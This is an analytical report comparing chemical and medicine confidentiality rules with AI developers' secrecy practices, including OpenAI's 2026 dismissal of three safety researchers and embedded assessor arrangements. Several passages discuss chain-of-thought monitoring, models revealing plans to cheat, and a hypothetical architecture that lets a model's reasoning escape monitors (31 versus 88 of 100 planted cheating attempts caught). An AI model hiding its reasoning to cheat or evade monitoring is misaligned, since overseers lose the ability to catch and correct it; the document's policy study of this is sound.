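An authorised official must certify that the statement is true. A company that wants to hide a chemical's exact name must also supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as possible without giving away the secret.

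The company must normally also justify the claim in writing. The act exempts some kinds of information from this requirement, so EPA at first accepts confidentiality claims for them without a justification.

| Information | Written justification | EPA review | End of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing processes, customers, suppliers, sales, exact volumes, recipes of mixtures | Not required at submission | Only if something prompts it | No fixed date |
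| Name of a chemical already on sale | Required | Every claim | Ten years from the first approved claim for that chemical |
| Most other business information | Required | At least a quarter of claims | Ten years from submission |

EPA has 90 days to approve or refuse a claim that needs review, and it may approve the claim in part. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and normally wait 30 days before releasing the information. The company can sue in federal court during that time, and EPA must then generally withhold the information until the court rules. If EPA misses the 90-day deadline, the claim stays in force.

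### What a company cannot keep secret

Section 14 does not protect the confidentiality of health and safety studies of chemicals that are on the market, or of new chemicals that companies must notify EPA about before making them. A company can still keep confidential any part of a study that discloses how it makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of a mixture, but not a general description of the process. If EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that the related secrets no longer deserve protection, and the manufacturer has 30 days to argue otherwise.

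Companies and environmental groups disagree about which parts of a report count as the study. EPA's definition excludes details such as internal product codes and marketing plans. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, challenged EPA's 2023 confidentiality rule before the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, and argued that the whole report should count. Trade groups challenged the same rule because they thought it allowed unlawful disclosures. The court left the definition in place but vacated certain other requirements, according to ELR's *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024).

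The chemical's name is harder to deal with than a product code. If a published study finds that "a substituted ester" damages the liver, a factory worker cannot tell whether she handles it. EWG's *Books II More Secret Chemicals* quotes an earlier EPA policy that treated the name as part of the study unless the name revealed a process or the make-up of a mixture. The current act protects a formula or molecular structure in a study on similar terms. A manufacturer can therefore argue that an expert could infer from the structure how to make the chemical, and EPA has to decide whether that is true.

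The act also gives some people access to confidential information. In an emergency, EPA must give it to a doctor, nurse, poison centre, public health official or first responder who asks for it and has a reasonable basis to suspect that it will help. The company can require a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement, but these can be provided after the disclosure. The doctor may then tell the patient. When there is no emergency, the doctor must sign before receiving the information, and EPA must give the company 15 days' notice. Congressional committees can obtain all the confidential information by written request. Anyone who gets protected information through these rules and knowingly passes it to someone not entitled to it can be imprisoned for up to a year.

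### Tracking a concealed name

When EPA agrees to keep a chemical's name secret, it assigns the chemical a unique code that is neither its real name nor its generic one. EPA must put the same code on all the non-confidential information it receives about that chemical. A researcher can then tell that a rat study and a later spill report concern the same chemical without knowing which one it is.

Every year EPA must publish a list of these codes with each claim's expiry date. If a claim expires, EPA refuses it, or the company withdraws it, EPA must link the real name to the code in the documents it has already published, as far as practicable. Declassified government information has no comparable code linking it across documents.

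All confidentiality claims for a chemical's name expire on the same date, however many companies make the chemical. The ten years run from the first approved claim after June 2016, so a claim filed in 2024 may lapse in 2026. Without this rule, which can seem harsh to later filers, each new filing would restart the ten years for everyone.

### The first expiries, in 2026

The first claims reached the ten-year limit on 22 June 2026. EPA must notify a company at least 60 days before its claim expires. The company can ask for up to ten more years, but it must do so at least 30 days before the expiry date and explain why it still needs secrecy. EPA must review every request. The act does not limit the number of renewals, so a company can keep its secret indefinitely if it can keep showing that disclosure would likely harm it.

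EPA announced the procedure on 6 January in *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), before it had finished the online tool for requests. Officials said they were "scrambling" to prepare the tool, according to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026). On 24 April EPA (2026) released the first list of expiring claims and said the tool was ready.

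The EPA's first list of expiring confidentiality claims gave 59 days' notice for a claim that expired on 22 June, one day short of the legal minimum, though lawyers who advise chemical companies called the release timely in National Law Review's *EPA Releases List of Expiring CBI Claims under TSCA* (2026). The list covered 40 days, and the lawyers counted 294 submissions with claims due to expire by the end of July. If the first list was typical, that would be about 2,700 submissions a year. The lawyers estimated more than 3,000 because they treated the list as covering about five weeks.

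EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) commits the agency to releasing nothing until it has given proper notice and finished any review, so companies don't lose protection when EPA is late. This is fair to companies that have done everything on time, but it means the ten-year limit works automatically only against those that fail to answer a timely notice. If EPA is slow, information can stay secret well past the limit.

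EPA has not made clear how hard it will be to renew a claim. Its form lets a company rely on the justification it filed with the original submission or, for a chemical's name, on one from another submission. But Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports that EPA warned at a webinar on 6 May that a justification it had once accepted might not support an extension. The warning seems right, because a company writing its justification in 2016 could hardly show that its information would still be worth hiding in 2026.

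In late May, EPA acknowledged in *CBI Claim Expiration* that its public inventory still lacked expiry dates for some concealed names. By 30 June the first claims had begun to expire, but EPA was falling further behind on its legal deadlines under the act as a whole, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). EPA's authority to charge companies the fees that help pay for the work was due to end on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. The published lists show which claims came up for renewal but not which ones EPA extended, so outsiders cannot tell from them how strict it has been.

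### A toxicity result that mentions the manufacturing process

Suppose a company sells a chemical used in paint. On 1 March 2027 it sends EPA a study of the chemical's effects on rats and claims that one page is confidential because it reveals the manufacturing process. The page contains three sentences:

- Rats that swallowed 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day developed liver damage.
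- The company made the test batch by heating the ingredients to 190°C with palladium, a metal.
- The liver damage probably came from palladium left in the batch.

The company cannot hide the dose or the liver damage, because they are health results for a chemical on sale. It can hide the temperature and the use of palladium, because they reveal how the chemical is made. The last sentence is both a health finding and a clue to the process, so EPA could publish that the damage probably came from a metal left over from manufacture and withhold the metal's name. If EPA found that painters faced an unreasonable risk and needed to know the name, it would have to release the name too, without considering the cost to the company.

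The company's overly broad claim may go unnoticed. EPA's 90-day review period ends on 30 May, and the agency has to check only a quarter of claims of this kind. Suppose it does not pick this one, and in July a toxicologist requests the study under the Freedom of Information Act. EPA must then review the claim and make the company justify all of it, including the part about the process, which needed no justification in March.

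On 1 October EPA upholds the confidentiality claim for the temperature and the metal's name and refuses it for everything else on the page. If the company receives the decision that day, EPA can publish the rest of the page on 31 October. The company can prevent this only by suing before then, in which case a judge decides.

A confidentiality claim about a manufacturing process normally has no end date. But if EPA makes a company justify such a claim and then upholds it, the act protects the information for ten years from that decision, in this case until 1 October 2037. The ordinary renewal procedure doesn't cover process information, so it is unclear what the company would have to do to keep the information secret after that. Without the toxicologist's request, the company could have kept the temperature secret for as long as it wished and the liver damage secret until at least 2037.

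### Clinical reports and the European Medicines Agency's Policy 0070

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, rules on companies' confidentiality claims before it publishes their documents. Its Policy 0070, adopted in October 2014, commits it to publish the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. These reports describe the methods and results of the company's trials on people. The policy does not cover animal studies or the part of the application that describes manufacturing, so the EMA does not have to rule on claims about many of a company's most valuable secrets.

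A company may propose redactions to protect patients' identities or commercially confidential information. EMA defines the latter as information that is not publicly available and whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. The company submits a copy of each report with the proposed redactions marked but still readable. For each commercial redaction, it also fills in a table row identifying the passage and explaining what harm publication would cause. A general statement that competitors would benefit is not enough.

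EMA's staff go through the table and accept or refuse each redaction, in whole or in part. They refuse if the information is already public or not innovative, if publishing it is in the public interest, or if the company's explanation is too weak. The company then prepares a final version that follows EMA's decisions. If it still disagrees, it can ask the EU's General Court to stop publication.

As with the rat study, if a trial report said that a drug had damaged patients' livers because of a residue from an unusual purification step, EMA would publish the finding of liver damage, and the company could try to justify hiding the purification step. But here an EMA official would read the company's claim before the report came out. The policy sets no expiry date for accepted redactions, but someone could later request the hidden passage under the EU's law on access to documents, which allows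 secrecy only for as long as the content justifies it.

EMA's report on the policy's first year, from October 2016, covered 3,279 documents with about 1.3 million pages. The agency accepted roughly a quarter of companies' proposed commercial redactions, and only about 0.01 percent of the published pages, or around 130, contained one. This figure excludes redactions that protect patients, which are much more common. Companies may have asked for more than they expected to get, so the high refusal rate does not prove bad faith. But the tiny number of pages with commercial redactions is good evidence that a regulator can publish very detailed reports about a product while hiding very little for commercial reasons.

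This kind of checking takes a lot of staff time. In August 2018 EMA stopped accepting new reports for publication because it was moving from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote and needed its staff for other work. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines but did not resume for others until September 2023, starting with those containing new active substances.

### EPA's backlog

EPA has kept its review programme open but has fallen behind on cases. Bergeson & Campbell's *CBI Review Statistics* reproduces the agency's figures for June 2020, when it had received 6,583 cases that needed review and made final decisions in 1,581. By April 2025, 17,364 cases were under review, according to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. The increase is partly due to a change in 2021, when EPA began to count each chemical in a submission as a separate case. The categories in the 2025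 table also add up to more than the stated total, and EPA warns that it may have to correct its figures.

EPA had decided 10,693 confidentiality cases by April 2025. It approved every claim it reviewed in 6,483 of them, refused every one in 3,042, and approved some claims and refused others in the rest. Companies therefore lost at least part of their claim in 39 percent of cases. Some of them may have had a real secret but justified the claim badly. Still, a company has little reason to keep its claim narrow if it knows EPA will probably not read it for years.

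EPA also had software problems in 2024, which it says it has since fixed. Because of them, it sent out final decisions on the names of only 254 of 520 chemicals that year. It had already used its option to add two years to the deadline for reviewing the names of chemicals in active use, which moved the deadline to February 2026.

EPA could shorten its queue of confidentiality claims by closely checking a random sample and penalising companies whose claims were plainly unfounded. Congress adopted the sampling when it let the agency review only a quarter of ordinary claims, but a company whose claim fails usually faces no penalty beyond losing confidentiality it was not entitled to.

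### Industry's objections

Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019), who advise chemical companies, argued that safety studies are expensive to produce and that access to them should reflect the owner's intellectual property. The worry is reasonable, because a rival could download a published study and use it to get the same chemical approved in another country without paying for the research. But regulators can publish the results and still address this by refusing a study from any company that has no right to use it. EMA's terms of use, for instance, forbid companies to use the published reports to apply for approval of their own medicines. Some risk remains, because regulators elsewhere may not enforce such a rule.

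In January 2020, the EU's Court of Justice rejected another argument from drug companies, that whole reports should be presumed confidential because a competitor could learn from how they are put together. PTC Therapeutics had tried to stop EMA from releasing a clinical study report, and MSD Animal Health had tried to block the release of toxicity studies of a veterinary medicine. Both lost because they had not shown specifically how disclosing particular passages would harm them.

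Other objections are about the work of renewing claims. A chemical company may have made dozens of submissions since 2016, and the employees who wrote them may have left. Steptoe reports that companies want EPA to let them renew claims by chemical rather than by submission. This would save work for both companies and EPA, and it need not weaken the review if companies still had to justify each kind of information they wanted to hide.

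In 2020 the Environmental Defense Fund and four other groups sued EPA over its handling of new chemicals. According to Mondaq, they accused it of unlawfully shielding information, among other things. In December 2025 the court ordered EPA to give the groups, but not the public, complete, unredacted copies of companies' notices about new chemicals. Steptoe counts about 84 notices, while Keller and Heckman's *TSCA CBI Claims Face Heightened Litigation and Imminent Expiration Deadlines* (2026) refers to several hundred. The groups' lawyers would have to file any secrets under seal, discuss them only in closed hearings, and destroy or return the copies when the case ended.

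The chemical maker Arkema sued in March to stop EPA from giving the lawyers its notices. It argued that the order was too broad, that the safeguards were too weak and that section 14 did not authorise the disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026) reports that in April the court moved EPA's deadline to 22 May so that the parties could try to resolve Arkema's concerns. Arkema's argument about authority looks weak, because the act requires EPA to disclose confidential information when a court orders it. Its complaint about breadth deserves more attention. The lawyers need to see redacted text to support their claim that EPA redacts too much, but a sample of the notices would probably be enough.

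## How AI companies decide what staff may not share

A frontier developer can forbid its employees to share a fact without having to convince anyone, whereas a chemical company that wants to keep a fact from the public has to convince a regulator, who may refuse. The developer can close a project to everyone outside a small team, treat a whole category of research as secret, and change either decision overnight. No large developer appears to have published rules on who makes these decisions, on what grounds and for how long, or on how an employee can contest one. Outsiders have to infer the practice from security announcements, press reports and a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

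### Restricted projects

In September 2024, OpenAI announced in its *update on safety and security practices* that it was dividing information more strictly among its staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that, under a policy of "information tenting", OpenAI let employees learn about a sensitive algorithm or product only if it had admitted them to that project. While the company was building o1, its first model to reason in writing before answering, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared part of the office. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some technology on computers cut off from other networks, controlled access to certain rooms with fingerprint scanners and blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them.

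Anthropic has divided its secrets in a similar way. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the company told people about each "compute multiplier" only if they needed to know. These discoveries let it train an equally good model with less computing power. Few people could therefore leak all of them, though more could leak one.

Google DeepMind's known restriction is on publishing research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Of the restrictions that have become public, this is the closest to a classification that expires after a set time, but Google has not published its criteria for calling a paper strategic.

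Limiting who knows about a project helps prevent theft, but it also makes objections less likely. A safety researcher cannot question a design she has never heard of, and the colleagues who know about it may have spent a year trying to make it work and be reluctant to criticize it.

### Weights, architectures and training methods

Of the three kinds of technical information that developers protect most closely, model weights are the most valuable to a thief but also the easiest to guard, because a leading model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorise access to its weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them.

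A model's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and the way information passes between them. Training methods are the steps a company uses to turn data into a finished model. A researcher can remember either one, so limits on outgoing data won't stop her from sharing it. The company therefore has to control who hears the idea and whom they talk to afterwards, and a leak inquiry can extend to an employee's personal phone as a result.

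OpenAI left GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware and training method out of its 2023 technical report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access close to that of its own employees. It told employees to share information with METR but excluded some categories, including "model architectures", because of the high risk of leaks. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports both the deal and the exclusion.

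The companies have good reason to fear theft. In March 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China. Weeks before the events at OpenAI became public, authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging discussions in the company's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

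### What an employee cannot look up

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists mishandling restricted data as misconduct, but the company has not published its rules for deciding which data is restricted. Other developers are no more open about their rules. Employees can presumably read the internal rules, though the OpenAI dispute suggests that even staff who worked with outsiders every week disagreed with the company about what those rules were.

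Confidentiality agreements also cover unmarked documents, so an employee always needs permission to discuss non-public work with an outside researcher. She most needs to know who can give permission, which facts it can cover and which channels she may use.

California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts the safety documents it must publish to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. The rule covers only those documents, not internal memos.

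### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, sometimes reveals that a model plans to cheat. Before joining OpenAI, they led a 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Jasmine Wang, a co-author, later co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

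In the summer of 2026, employees of several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He told the Journal that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

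Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. People the Journal interviewed said its scope had caused friction. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, so Korbak's job now included talking to him, which he did on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

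On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, used a technique that made it more powerful but exposed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them.

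Section 980 of California's Labor Code may have limited what OpenAI could ask to see on the phones. It generally forbids employers to demand employees' personal messages, but lets them ask for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI could probably use that exception for chats with a suspected leaker, but it would have a weaker case for reading anything else on the phones. Neither side has publicly described how far the search went.

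### Two accounts of the dismissals

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Neither disputes that OpenAI had brought METR into the investigation, that the researchers used Signal, or that OpenAI dismissed them after a leak inquiry. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune of a "pattern of misconduct" involving a number of violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

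| Disputed point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on sensitive information | They violated clear policies | They followed the working norms of the time; rules for the METR inquiry were still taking shape |
| Leaks to outsiders | They mishandled sensitive information; OpenAI has not described it publicly | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it; its use was not the only reason for the dismissals | Leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason; Korbak calls them basic security practice |
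| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI told her that repeated access was the reason |
| Safety advocacy | It played no part | Korbak and Balesni publicly called it the real reason |

The dispute about email is especially hard to follow. Wang, quoted in Financial Express, says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and the IT department didn't remove it when she later asked. She says her phone showed the executive's mail together with her own, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again. If OpenAI had no objection to the access, its complaint must be about something else she did, which it has not identified.

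On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They denied being the source of The Information's story and wrote that their dismissals had frightened former colleagues. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the safety field. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations.

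OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). They alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgave good-faith mistakes, and that it generally kept personnel matters private. They agreed that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

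The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written account of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that he learned only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with "no details on what I said or did or when". Privacy is a reasonable ground for not publicly discussing an employee's conduct, but it does not explain why the employee would receive no written account.

### Congress and the months that followed

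On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman eleven sets of questions. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) lists some of them. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. Citing The New York Times, they added that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

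The lawmakers asked for an answer by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published one, and twenty members of the minority party cannot compel it to answer without a subpoena. California's lawsuit of 16 November could go further, because it alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to give the state's lawyers internal records, possibly including those of the leak inquiry.

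The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in mid-November. It is unclear whether employees will tell the assessors as much as Korbak told METR.

### Did OpenAI retaliate?

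The circumstances justify suspicion. All three researchers had criticised the direction of the industry, and two were pressing OpenAI to give up a kind of design that could be worth a great deal of money. OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour, within weeks of that campaign, and has not released its evidence. It had done something similar in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, which Zvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, he asked which part was confidential, and the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had publicly given its safety team a four-year planning horizon.

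Other facts suggest otherwise. The inquiry began with a news story about a closely guarded design, so OpenAI had a reason to investigate that was unrelated to anyone's opinions. The investigators also questioned employees other than these three. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and nobody has reported that the company dismissed signatories as a group. But signing a statement with hundreds of colleagues is a much smaller act than helping an outside auditor or organising an industry agreement against a design your employer may want to use.

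Balesni came to allow for a less sinister explanation, writing that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The public evidence fits that theory about as well as it fits deliberate punishment. It also fits a third possibility, that at least one of the three broke an important rule and nobody has disclosed it. OpenAI may have had different reasons for each dismissal, so evidence against one researcher would prove nothing about the other two.

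A court would not need to find a single motive. The three were very probably covered employees under SB 53, but their conversations with Greenblatt would not count as protected disclosures. Balesni's appeal to a senior executive might count, if that executive had authority over him and he had reasonable cause to believe that unreadable models posed a catastrophic danger. If he showed that the appeal contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, and to do so it would have to rely on the undisclosed findings of its inquiry.

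### Unclear rules and frightened colleagues

The case is better evidence of unclear rules than of retaliation. OpenAI had agreed to METR's inquiry, and METR had hired Greenblatt. Balesni says he had permission to speak with Greenblatt and checked with his managers throughout. By the researchers' account, the company had approved the person and the subject but objected to the messaging app. An employee could easily assume that permission to talk to someone included permission to message him.

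OpenAI may still have had good reasons to insist on its own channels. When messages delete themselves, an employer cannot find out what its employees told an outsider. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also warned companies that their duty to preserve evidence covers such messages, and the Hugging Face breach was bound to attract investigators. OpenAI has not said publicly that it considered this. The deletion hurt the researchers too, because the missing messages might have cleared them. A rule such as "discuss the investigation only on company systems" would have protected both the company and the researchers, but OpenAI has not shown that it gave them one.

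Evidence that the dismissals silenced other employees is weaker. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders, and Wang worried that employees would be too scared to tell auditors what was going on. Both have an interest in the claim, but frightened colleagues would also be likely to turn to them. Zvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people at OpenAI made no public comment on the affair, which could reflect fear, legal advice or ignorance of the facts. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees still described unreleased models to a reporter in November, but only anonymously.

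Zvi also argues that OpenAI's endorsement of the letter's recommendations proves little, because the company would have endorsed them even if it did not intend to follow them. Published rules on contact with outside researchers would be better evidence of its intentions, as would figures showing how many safety concerns employees raised before and after October. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has few problems or its employees are afraid to mention them.

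### A memo about an architecture that is harder to monitor

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a safety researcher at a frontier developer writes a memo of four sentences about its next model:

1. The model passes part of its reasoning from step to step through an internal loop, as numbers that people cannot read.
2. The loop lets it solve difficult coding problems with 40 percent less computing power.
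3. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning caught 31 of 100 planted attempts to cheat, compared with 88 for the previous model.
4. The loop causes the drop, so better monitors are unlikely to reverse it.

The company has probably restricted the memo before the researcher writes it, because the project is already closed to outsiders and that restriction covers everything written about it. Whoever set up the project, perhaps its leader or the security team, made that decision without considering the finding in sentence 3, which did not yet exist. A government analyst who copies a secret passage has to name the document it came from, but the researcher may be able to cite only the project's name.

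The company has a strong commercial reason to hide sentences 1 and 2, which would save a competitor months of work. It can also argue that revealing sentence 3 is dangerous, because someone trying to misuse the model would learn that the monitors are weak. That argument has some merit until the company adds other safeguards. But the company may want to hide the number only because it is embarrassing. US rules prohibit officials from classifying a document for that reason, while no comparable public rule binds companies.

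The company can share sentence 3 on its own because it gives the finding without the design. A regulator, a board member or an outside researcher would learn from it that oversight has become much weaker, but not how the model works. Sentence 4 is harder to share because, like the line about palladium in the rat study, it combines the finding with its cause. The company could attribute the finding to "a change in the architecture" and leave out the loop. A competitor would still learn that the company had probably found a use for less readable reasoning, and confirmation that an approach works can be valuable even without the details. But academic researchers have published designs of this general kind since 2024, so the broad idea is not secret. The commercial loss would therefore be limited, and the recipient would learn something important, which is that the company cannot fix the problem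 by buying better monitors.

Balesni says he removed the secrets from his proposal before showing it to Greenblatt, which suggests that this kind of editing is practical. His case also shows why the author should not have to edit alone. If a second person from outside the project had approved the edited version and kept a copy, OpenAI could have checked exactly what he was allowed to share.

To contest the restriction, the researcher can ask her manager to release sentence 3 or report a safety concern through the company's internal channel. That channel would examine whether the model is safe enough, not whether the finding should be secret. She could also approach a senior executive or a director, as Balesni did, if she knows one. No developer has a public procedure that gives her a deadline, written reasons or a reviewer with no stake in the project. SB 53 would let her take the memo to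 California's Attorney General if the danger met its definition of catastrophic risk, but that is a drastic step for getting one sentence to a colleague on another team.

No public source gives an end date for the restriction. Releasing the model would not necessarily end it, because developers often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The ten years that chemical companies get would be far too long in an industry where leading designs can be out of date within two. A sensible limit for the design might be one year, renewable for a stated reason and ending early if a competitor publishes the same idea. The finding matters most before the company uses the model widely, even internally, so its restriction should last only as long as the company needs to fix the weakness and should end no later than the decision to launch.

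| | Classified memo | Chemical safety study | Architecture memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An official with authority to classify | The company makes a claim; EPA can refuse it | Probably the project's leader or security staff |
| Ground | Damage to national security | Substantial harm to the company's competitive position | No public test |
| Treatment of the safety finding | Marked separately from other paragraphs | Open if the chemical is on the market | At the company's discretion |
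| Challenge | By authorised holders, with appeal to a panel from several agencies | EPA reviews claims, including when someone requests the study | No public procedure |
| End | Normally within 10 years | Often 10 years, renewable; no fixed date for most process secrets | No public rule |

The comparison makes the older systems look a little better than they are, because both are slow. A company with one headquarters and a few thousand employees should be able to answer a challenge in days.

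### Would formal labels slow research?

Researchers at frontier developers constantly write chats, code comments and half-finished notes, and an official procedure for each would be intolerable. A company could instead keep its general restriction on a project and require a separate decision only for documents that report a safety result. Suppose 500 researchers each produce two of these documents a month and spend five minutes on each, separating the result from the design. That comes to about 83 hours a month, roughly half of one person's working time. These figures are invented, but the work would have to take many times longer to delay a model.

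The more serious objection is that employees will mark too much as restricted. An employee may lose her job for sharing too much but loses nothing by restricting too much, so a cautious one will mark everything. Auditors have found needless classification in government files, which supports this. After October 2026, OpenAI staff have even more reason to be cautious.

A nervous employee at an AI company already treats every unlabelled document as secret. Confidentiality labels could hardly make her more careful, and she might learn from them for the first time that some things are safe to discuss. To keep the labels accurate, the company could put on each one the name of the person who chose it, let labels expire by default, and have someone outside the project check a random sample every quarter. It could also publish how many labels the checker overturned without revealing technical secrets.

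Dated labels with stated reasons would also help companies, because they are good evidence that the owner took the reasonable steps trade-secret law expects to keep information secret. Labelling trivial material confidential makes a company's other labels less convincing. OpenAI would also find it easier to defend a disputed dismissal if it could point to a label that the employee had seen and ignored.

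The same evidence could harm a whistleblower, because a clear label makes a breach easier to prove. Employees therefore have reason to distrust a labelling system designed only by the security team. Each label would need to state that it does not restrict legally protected reports. The rules would also have to specify who can approve contact with an outside researcher, which channels that person allows, and how soon an employee will get an answer.

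## What staff may tell outside assessors and what assessors may publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give selected embedded assessors access to material that employees normally may not share. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Amodei proposed the idea in an essay on 12 September, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would give assessors "employee-like access". An engineer who knows that her team skipped a safety test may see a nearby assessor as the ideal person to tell, because he understands the test, may be able to check the records, and has been invited by the company to ask questions.

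### Why an assessor is not a whistleblowing channel

An embedded assessor answers questions agreed with the company, such as whether its models try to evade monitoring. The company selects his organisation, and their contract sets what he may see, whom he may interview and what he may publish. Unless the contract requires it, he has no duty to investigate the engineer's complaint, tell her the outcome or keep her name from her manager. He also can't order the company to run the missing test.

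An employee who reports a concern only to a private outside assessor may have no legal protection, because neither SB 53 nor the federal trade-secret immunity covers such a report. She can rely instead on the company's permission, since she breaches no confidentiality agreement if she tells the assessor only what the company has cleared her to share. But she needs to know exactly what that permission covers. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believed they had followed the rules for working with outsiders.

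Assessors can still publish what they find, which compliance officers can't. But they need employees' help to find it, because assessors who read only test results may never notice that one is missing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of staff interviews, "They tell you what you're missing," according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

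### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that the company was developing three tiers for outside evaluators:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
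2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
3. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights. METR was the only evaluator in it.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. An engineer there should therefore not need new permission for each conversation. She could tell METR that her team skipped a test, as long as she left out customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, which are excluded.

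The exclusion for privileged information could keep METR from learning about the skipped test. If the engineer had first reported it to one of Anthropic's lawyers, the lawyer's notes might be privileged, in which case METR could not read them. METR could still ask her what happened, but it would have to know there was something to ask about.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but METR is at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. A bank cannot choose its inspectors or end their access, and the law requires it to answer their questions.

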